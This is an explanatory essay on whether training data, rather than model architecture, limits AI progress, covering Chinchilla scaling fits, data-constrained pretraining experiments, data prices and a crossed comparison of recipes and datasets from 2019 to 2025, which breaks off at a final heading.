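# Is data, rather than model architecture, the binding constraint on AI? Distillation, tailored datasets and how to test them

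## The claim and the ideas needed to understand it

Building a modern AI model takes a design, data to train it on, and the computing power to do the training. Many researchers hold that data now matters most of the three. In their view, AI systems improve mainly because people train them on better data, and the model's design makes comparatively little difference. The idea is older than chatbots. A laboratory that accepts it will pay people to collect, clean and write training data before paying them to invent new kinds of network.

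### What goes into a trained model

Suppose a retailer wants software that sorts customer complaints into four categories: billing, delivery, faulty product and other. Its engineers would probably use a neural network, a mathematical function made of many layers of simple connected units. The network takes in the text of a complaint and outputs a category. How it chooses the category depends on its parameters, numbers that start out more or less random and that training adjusts. A small language model has a few billion parameters.

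The *architecture* is the design of the network before any training, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and how information passes from one word of the complaint to another. Most language models today use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism computes, for each word, how much weight to give the other words in view.

*Model recipe* is a wider term. It covers the architecture plus the starting values of the parameters, the training schedule and the optimiser, which is the rule for changing the parameters after each batch of examples. The simplest such rule is:

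new value = old value − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises as the parameter rises, and η is the *learning rate*, the size of the step. If η is too large, each correction overshoots and training may never settle. If it is too small, the training budget runs out while the model is still far from its best. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore make a good recipe look bad. Patel and Han (2026) compared model recipes from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They searched for a good learning rate for the recipes at several model sizes, but still warned that imperfect tuning made their figures for recipes less certain than the error bars implied.

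The *data* is whatever the model learns from. For the retailer, it might be 5,000 old complaints, each labeled with the category a clerk chose. Engineers count text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. If the retailer's complaints average 200 tokens, one pass over all 5,000 with a three-billion-parameter model takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about two billion times as much.

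That gap exists because the retailer would start with a model that has already been trained. Training usually runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a developer trains the network to predict the next token across a huge general collection of text, much of it from the web. The retailer would take the resulting *base model*, which already handles English, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that this later training can use examples of the desired output or positive and negative reinforcement. With examples, the model learns to reproduce the clerk's category. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, perhaps a few lines of reasoning and then a category, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. Training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more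 likely, but it cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes.

To check whether any of this worked, the retailer needs a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with known answers, such as 500 complaints kept out of training. Researchers use broader tests in the same way. Patel and Han used OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. A benchmark measures only a sample of a model's ability, and developers can raise the score by training on material that resembles the test.

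A *compute multiplier* is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. If an old method needs 10¹⁹ FLOPs to reach 60% on a benchmark and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁸, the new method has a compute multiplier of 4. The improvement can come from the recipe or the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a change to the network and a better filter for training text can both lower the compute that a given ability requires, so both kinds of improvement can be measured in the same unit. The multiplier can vary with scale, and an improvement that helps little in a small experiment may help a great deal in a large one.

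### The claim in print

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, made an early historical case that data is the constraint in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge. For each of six celebrated results, he looked up how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time.

| Result | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
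| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old at the time of the successes, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets "might have been limiting factors", and he was right to be cautious. Six famous successes are a small, hand-picked sample. The dating also favours his thesis, because he counts each algorithm from its first proposal, ignoring later changes, but counts Watson's documents from their latest update. Computers also became far faster over the same decades. If hardware had been the obstacle, old algorithms would still have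 succeeded late and on recent datasets, so the table would look much the same. He mentions hardware but does not measure how long before each success it became available.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online school Coursera, made a narrower and more practical claim under the name *data-centric AI*. Machine learning practitioners usually hold the dataset fixed and work on the code. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he proposed holding the code fixed and systematically engineering the data instead. His main example is a steel plant where, he says, fixing inconsistent labels succeeded after months of work on the model had failed. The retailer has the same problem if one clerk files "the vase arrived smashed" under delivery and another files it under faulty product. Ng uses learning theory to explain why inconsistent labels do so much harm. With m examples,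 error can fall in proportion to 1/m if the labels follow one consistent rule, but may fall only as 1/√m if they are noisy. Halving the error with noisy labels would then take four times as many examples, rather than twice as many.

Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* limits his advice to focus on data to "many practical applications", especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples. MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from a course built around this idea, teaches students to improve the data first and then try other models on the improved data.

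James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, made the most extreme form of the claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). After a year of training image and text generators, he reported that models with quite different designs end up behaving alike when they learn from the same data. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and "nothing else" does. The post contains no measurements, and its claim applies only to models with enough parameters and training time. The claim is therefore about the result of training when compute is plentiful. Two architectures could converge on the same behaviour even if one requires a hundred times the compute, and that difference may decide what someone with a finite budget can build.

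### Morris's four breakthroughs

Jack Morris, a machine-learning researcher, published the best-known recent version of this claim in 2025, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris reduces the history of language models to four breakthroughs and argues that the ideas behind all of them are old. He traces the training objective for language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the relevant form of reinforcement learning to 1992. In his account, the new element in each breakthrough was a source of data that had not been used at scale before.

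| Breakthrough | New source of data | Did it also need a new method? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images | Least of the four: the type of network was over 20 years old |
| Transformer language models (2017–2018) | Text from the web | Yes, to use the text at an affordable cost |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF (2022) | People's judgements of which text is good | Yes, to turn judgements into a reward |
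| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, 2024; DeepSeek's R1) | Verifiers: programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer | Yes, to learn from checked attempts |

To support the thesis, Morris argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have trained LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time, or something else on text from the web. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, a state-space model, until it roughly equalled a transformer trained on the same data. That result suggests a limit on how much a model can learn from a given dataset. But the team needed hundreds of adjustments to get it, so it is weak evidence that any architecture would have worked as well.

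The LSTM is the harder case for him. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at several compute budgets. In Epoch AI's reading of their results, the modern transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments were tiny, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at the scale of a commercial model. If it does, training an LSTM on the whole web would have been possible in principle but unaffordable.

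The problem is different for human feedback and reasoning. People have always had opinions about text, and calculators and compilers had existed for decades before 2024, but researchers had to find workable ways to train language models on them. Morris credits RLHF to a 2022 paper, with the caveat "to my knowledge", but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents on human preferences by 2017. For reasoning, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, notes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that DeepSeek presented its training procedure as a new or at least modified algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, also counts both kinds of reinforcement learning as algorithmic changes that efficiency figures do not capture.

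Morris could cite Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which points out that reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work partly because better data had made base models good enough to earn some reward from the start. The method and the data needed each other, so it may be impossible to say which deserves the credit. Morris also risks winning the argument by definition, because if "a source of data" means anything a model can learn from, every advance in learning will involve one.

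### Three different statements

People who say "it's all about the data" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

*Data drove past progress.* Lists of breakthroughs are a poor test of this historical claim because data, methods and hardware changed together. A proper test separates them by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets in every combination. Patel and Han did this for 2019 to 2025, at small scale and for pretraining only. They estimated a compute multiplier of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes.

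*Data limits progress now.* Testing this claim means improving the data a little today while holding the recipe and the compute fixed, measuring how much performance rises, and then doing the same for each of the other inputs. Past gains can't replace that experiment, because an input may have produced most of a decade's gains and then run out of easy improvements. This may be true of data, since most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same crawl of the web, which they call a finite stock. Morris relies on past breakthroughs, without this test, when he predicts that the next one will come from an untapped source such as video or robots.

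*A practitioner with a task should work on the data before changing the model.* This is advice about how to spend the next week, and testing it requires comparisons on particular tasks, with the same effort spent once on the data and once on the model. The advice could be right for the retailer even if architecture were what limited the leading laboratories, because the retailer can download models that use everybody else's work on architecture. It could also be wrong for the retailer even if the laboratories were very short of data, because some larger model might already sort the complaints almost perfectly without any fine-tuning.

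### Choosing a model is not choosing an architecture

The practical advice contrasts "the data" with "the model", but a retailer that changes the model rarely changes only the architecture. It swaps one base model for another, and each base model is shaped by everything its developer trained it on.

Model architectures are often similar. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, notes how similar in structure GPT-2, from 2019, still is to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Many of the differences save memory or computation. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Changes within a model family can be even smaller. Meta's engineers wrote that Llama 3's architecture does not differ significantly from Llama 2's, and they attributed Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to a larger scale of training.

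The experiment that best illustrates the point is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues. They compared two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, both transformers built from nearly the same parts. They gave both identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models performed poorly at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

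The researchers noticed that Qwen, before any reinforcement learning, already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches. Llama seldom did, so reinforcement learning had very little of this behaviour to strengthen. They kept Llama's architecture and changed its data. They drew two sets of text from a collection of mathematical web pages, one rich in such behaviour and one with little of it, rewrote both in the same format, and trained a copy of Llama on each. After the same reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the rich set performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, so extra compute cannot explain the difference between the two copies.

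Countdown is one narrow game, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained each version of the Llama models on a further 220 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size on mathematical benchmarks, though the extra compute may have helped too. The kind of mathematical text also mattered. In a smaller trial fixed at 20 billion tokens, one collection of web pages produced large gains after reinforcement learning and another produced barely any.

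The experiments show that changing the data, with the architecture untouched, was enough to close the gap between Llama and Qwen. Neither proves that pretraining data caused the gap in the first place. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did, but they call the details of both models' pretraining opaque. Later training also does not easily remove a base model's existing tendencies. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reports a similar persistence in how models balance being informative against being kind. The choice of base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects on that balance than the feedback dataset or the training method that followed.

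If the retailer replaces Llama with Qwen and finds fewer complaints in the wrong pile, it has a good reason to keep Qwen. But the two models differ in training data and compute as well as architecture, so the improvement is not evidence that architecture matters more than data. It may come mostly from the work Alibaba put into Qwen's training text.

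## What it means for data to be the binding constraint

Calling data a binding constraint means that it limits progress now. This is a separate claim from saying that data drove past progress or that it is the cheapest thing to improve.

### The definition

Constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematics that studies how to get the best result from limited inputs. Let P* be the best performance a developer can reach, and let c be the cap on one input, such as the number of training examples available. The input is a *binding constraint* if raising c slightly, while every other cap stays where it is, raises P*. The rate of that rise,

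λ = ∂P*/∂c,

is the input's *shadow price*. It is zero whenever the best plan leaves some of the input unused, because a higher cap would only add to the leftovers.

Suppose the retailer has 5,000 labelled complaints and has rented a processor for a week. If fine-tuning takes an hour, a second processor would not lower the error rate, so compute does not bind. If another 500 labelled complaints would cut the error rate from 8% to 7%, data binds, and its shadow price is one percentage point per 500 complaints.

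Several inputs can bind at once, so it is usually useful to estimate the shadow price of each, which is how much one more unit of it would improve the result. Shadow prices also depend on the model recipe, since a recipe that lets the model learn more from each example changes how much the next example helps.

The input that contributed most in the past may have a shadow price of zero today. The retailer's first 5,000 complaints might have raised accuracy from 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to 92%, while the next 5,000 add nothing. Which input to improve also depends on cost. If labelling 500 complaints costs $2,000 and a slightly larger base model gives the same gain for $50, the retailer should get the larger model, even though data is the binding constraint.

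### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage, a classification it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of *quantity* means that a developer has the right sort of data but too little of it. Chinese text is an example. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English.

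A shortage of *quality* means the data covers the right skill but demonstrates it badly. A developer might have plenty of mathematics homework from the web but few careful, step-by-step solutions to hard problems. The retailer has this shortage if its clerks disagree about where a smashed vase belongs.

A shortage of *coverage* means that the skill is missing from the data altogether. Forethought's example is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them. If the retailer starts selling flat-pack furniture, its old complaints will contain nothing about missing screws, so adding another 10,000 of them won't help.

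Most of the mathematics about data concerns quantity. The standard formula uses the number of tokens, and their quality affects only its fitted constants. Coverage plays little part, because researchers usually test models on the same kind of text they were trained on.

### How far a bigger model can replace data

That formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

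L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

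The researchers used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, and their formula is usually called the Chinchilla law. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Gopher's developers had put too much of their compute into parameters and too little into training tokens. Data did not limit them, because they could have used more text.

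The law also shows how much data a larger model can save. With compute fixed, the product N × D is fixed, so 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter penalty then falls by about a% of itself, and the data penalty rises by about b% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel:

a × (A/N^a) = b × (B/D^b)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition using calculus. Under this condition, the parameter penalty is b/a times the data penalty, so their sum is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

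Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the parameter penalty vanishes. The developer can then let the data penalty grow until it alone equals the old total. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss as before:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published exponents, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data.

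The exponents are uncertain, so the result needs checking against other fits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different text collection with the two exponents set equal. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted it to its own small models.

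The Chinchilla law adds the penalties separately, which implies that an extra parameter lowers loss by the same amount however much data the model has seen. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing parameters and data together lowers loss by more than the law predicts, so it raised the sum of the penalties to a power. Equal loss still requires an equal sum, so the formula for the saving still holds, with new exponents.

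| Fit | a | b | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on another team's models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
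| Videau and colleagues, on their own models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

All of these are extrapolations to a model nobody can build, but none of them implies that a larger model could replace more than about 90% of the data.

### What happens when data has a cap

A numerical example shows how data becomes the scarcer input. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43), a one-billion-parameter model makes nearly the best use of its compute at 23 billion tokens. At that point, adding one parameter lowers the loss as much as adding 23 tokens and requires the same extra compute, so the developer has no reason to prefer either.

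Suppose only those 23 billion tokens exist, the model sees each one once, and compute keeps growing. All the extra compute must then go into parameters.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Value of one more token | Value of a token per unit of compute, relative to a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 0.04 parameters | 1.0 |
| 10 billion | 2.32 | 1 parameter | 2.2 |
| 100 billion | 2.23 | 21 parameters | 4.9 |
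| 1 trillion | 2.19 | 480 parameters | 11 |

With the cap on training text, even infinitely many parameters would only bring the loss down to 2.16. Without the cap, a developer could use the compute in the 100-billion row to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 230 billion tokens and reach a lower loss of 2.12.

Compute still binds in every row, because a larger model always helps a little, but the gain from adding more compute has become small while the gain from adding more data has stayed large. The exact losses are somewhat uncertain, since Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law errs most, by up to several per cent, when parameters and data are far out of balance.

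Real developers can also train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit fell quickly. Qin and colleagues built on this to test which input is the binding constraint for a model of a given size. If more passes or paraphrases still lower the loss, training is compute-bound. If they no longer help but fresh text would, it is data-bound. If even fresh text wouldn't help, it is model-bound, and only more parameters can lower the loss.

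They found that repeating data stops helping sooner for larger models. By their fitted formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition helps at most as much as adding new data about four times the size of the dataset. For a model with seven billion parameters, the figure is about one and a half times. This second figure is a projection, since their largest model had 600 million parameters, but it suggests that large models become data-bound early.

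### Experiments that stretch a fixed dataset

Repeating text is a crude way to use spare compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount, but set no limit on compute.

The experiments began with the standard recipe of increasing the number of parameters and passes over the data. Eventually the models overfitted, meaning they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Compute was no longer the binding constraint in the strict sense, because using more of it did not improve the models.

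The researchers then increased *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called *ensembling*. The loss now fell steadily as models became larger and more numerous. The standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match an ensemble of five models that they actually trained, and 5.17 times as much to match the projected limit of infinitely many infinitely large models.

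They also trained an existing Llama model further on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks when their predictions were averaged. One model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure probably overstates the gain, because they had improved the training settings for the small dataset, while the model trained on the full dataset used the settings from an earlier paper.

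Later work supports the general result. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that each further pass over the data does more harm through overfitting than the one before, especially in large models, and that strong weight decay removes about 70% of this harm. By their formula, it is better to train larger models for fewer passes. In one comparison with equal compute and 500 million distinct tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes beat one with 700 million parameters trained for ten.

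In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues added a training exercise in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. This helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), training on rephrased documents lowered the loss even after ensembling could lower it no further.

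These gains contradict the view that only the dataset matters. They give less support to the view that architecture matters, because the main experiments kept an ordinary Llama-style transformer and changed how it was trained. For example, Xu and colleagues found that strong weight decay removed the apparent advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, over models that predict the next token when text is scarce. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42.

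A better recipe also lowers the value of additional data, but not to zero. Kim and colleagues estimate that loss falls with data at about the same rate under their recipe as under the old one, with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24. If so, a 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency reduces the value of one more token by only about a third. The relief would also be temporary. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by 3%. Under the Chinchilla law, a fourfold increase in compute calls for about twice the data, so the efficiency gain would cover about two and a half years of growth.

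### Patel's argument from human learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that the shortage has a deeper cause. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, he argues that AI systems learn far less from each example than people do. The argument has four premises:

1. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood.
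2. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as many.
3. The gap remains after pretraining. An educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to demonstrate each new skill, and reinforcement learning may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.
4. Larger models cannot close the gap, because under the Chinchilla law even infinitely many parameters cut the need for data only about tenfold.

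Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" and that AI has advanced mainly by receiving more and better data.

The fourth premise is well supported, since the fits above give savings of 2.7 to 8.5 times. Better recipes add to this, but gains in experiments so far have been around five or ten times, and Patel's gap is thousands of times larger.

Critics mostly object that the comparison is unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years watching things move, judging distances and controlling a body, while a neural network with random parameters has none of that experience. A fairer comparison would be with a trained model, which can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

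A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on what they already know. They disguised the objects in a simple video game so that, for example, ladders no longer looked like ladders. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with about two minutes for the original.

Patel anticipates some of this. His count of 200 million tokens already includes childhood, but not sights and physical sensations. Including them would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and cut the gap to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. He replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent despite missing much of this input. He answers the suggestion that evolution did the pretraining by arguing that the genome is far too small to store a large model's parameters, though it could store a good way of learning.

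The critics are right that 20 hours of driving lessons should not be compared with a self-driving company's whole dataset, because the learner also has 16 years of general experience. But nobody has an algorithm that can take in those 16 years of experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours, so prior experience does not fully explain why people need less data than models. The rest of the gap is hard to measure, partly because models also learn far more facts and languages than any person does.

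Poor sample efficiency does not by itself make data a binding constraint. Patel points out that AI companies can afford to train inefficiently because they can use the trained model in billions of conversations. For common office work, they can buy enough examples. A shortage of data matters more in jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, because nobody can prepare examples of those problems in advance.

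### Whether a better algorithm would remove the constraint

If current methods waste data, better methods should need less of it. Forethought uses this point to argue that a lack of data will not stop a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster without much more hardware.

Under this argument, today's methods would need millions of recorded examples to automate each job, but automated researchers could first look for a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Those examples would be quick to gather, since 1,000 people in a job would produce over 300 years of recorded experience in four months.

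Forethought argues that learning algorithms generalise differently from trained models, in response to the concern that an algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in a hospital or a factory. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained to play chess cannot play Go. The transformer was designed for text and is now also used for images, sound and robots.

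Those examples show that good learning algorithms can be general, but not that anyone will soon find one as efficient as a person. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time. Data could therefore be a binding constraint today even if the argument is right that better methods might remove it.

Forethought also expects data to slow progress in several ways:

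- Shortages of quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Automating AI research may also require records of skills that few people write down, such as judging which experiment is worth running.
- Developers now improve data largely by filtering human work or paying experts. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, there will be no better human work to collect, and the systems will have to create better examples themselves.
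- AI systems understand the transformer partly because people have written so many tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI system has just invented will have no such literature, so other AI systems may use it badly at first.
- Companies may refuse to share records of their work, since those records could help their competitors.

Forethought would be surprised if the problems with surpassing experts and learning new techniques made the explosion take more than twice as long. This judgement concerns an unprecedented event, and no one has yet tested it experimentally.

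### How much public text is left

The newest published estimate is Stan's August 2026 report that Epoch AI expects the world's supply of high-quality public text to run out within six years, or by about 2032. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the usable stock was around 300 trillion tokens and that models would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The newer estimate may therefore repeat the end of the earlier range.

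Such a date reflects only the quantity of data. It leaves out private material, such as the contents of the Chinese apps WeChat and Douyin, which Stan says outside developers cannot use. Data can also become the constraint long before developers run out of it. A developer who filters the web down to its best few per cent may already want more data of that quality, and specialists in mathematics or less common languages have much smaller collections to use.

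### What the price of data shows

AI companies increasingly pay for data that the web does not contain. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies that supply it, puts the price of one record of how a user carried out a task at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. A complete record of a piece of professional work can cost about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400. Suppliers also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as a simulated company with its own email, calendar and booking system, and hire experts to write the scoring rules.

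The compute to train on one such record is cheap by comparison. Suppose the record contains 20,000 tokens, the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One pass over the record takes 30 seconds and costs less than two cents. If the developer turns the record into a practice task and the model makes 1,000 attempts of the same length, the compute costs about $22.

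The totals look different. According to Huxiu, Surge AI, one of the largest data suppliers, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 from all its customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and training. Most of that compute went to experiments and to training on data that cost far less per token than an expert's work.

Neither comparison shows which input is scarcer. A company that can buy both will keep buying each until the last dollar spent on data improves its models as much as the last dollar spent on compute. At that point its budget is the binding constraint, and the size of each bill mainly reflects how much of each input it bought. Prices can also be misleading. Developers collected most of their web text for little more than the cost of downloading it, but their models would be useless without it.

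A high price for data may also reflect the cost of supplying it. Huxiu reports that suppliers base their quotes on what an expert's time normally costs, so a lawyer's annotations would be expensive even if they improved a model very little. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies and so is not a neutral source on demand, estimates that the leading laboratories have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need.

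What buyers do after the purchase is better evidence. Huxiu says that AI companies have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, which means training a model with and without a dataset. The difference in performance is a direct estimate of the dataset's value to them. Some buyers found the data was a mess and blacklisted the supplier.

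## Whether past progress came from data or from model design

Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most "algorithmic progress" in AI is really progress in data. Forecasters use the term for any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so it includes gains from better training text as well as from better networks.

The remainder is large. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this comes to a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A later essay by Ho for Epoch AI lists central estimates of 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges from 1.1 to 300. All these estimates rely on whichever models developers happened to release. In the 2024 model, Ho and colleagues also assumed that every laboratory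 had equally good software at any given time, and Ho accepts that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Millidge bases his case on experience in the field and describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes". His clearest example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their architectures and training set-ups are almost identical, yet Qwen3 performs much better. Millidge credits its training data, which included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. But Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

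Other comparisons between finished models have the same problem. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same performance on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. Gopher learned from about 20 times as much text from books, which might explain the difference. DeepMind might also have tuned its training better.

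Millidge therefore proposed training model recipes from 2022 and 2025 on datasets from both years, with the same compute. He expected the datasets to explain most of the gain.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven datasets

Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026, using one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025.

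The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Later recipes have better optimisers, starting parameter values and ways of representing word order. They also change normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range.

The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web. Its builders trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model's performance.

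Patel and Han used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The largest is enough to train a model of roughly 300 million parameters, and Meta used almost four million times as much compute for its largest Llama 3 model. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training text. All the models split text into tokens in the same way and processed passages of up to 2,048 tokens.

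The models couldn't be ranked by loss, because loss depends on the text a model has to predict. A model trained on pages linked from Reddit has an advantage in predicting other such pages. The comparison instead used each model's scores on the OLMES benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the move from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset had a compute multiplier of 12.0. The move from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is one multiplier divided by the other. Since multipliers compound, logarithms give a fairer idea of the shares:

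log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 0.66

By this measure data supplied about two thirds of the two gains taken together.

### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

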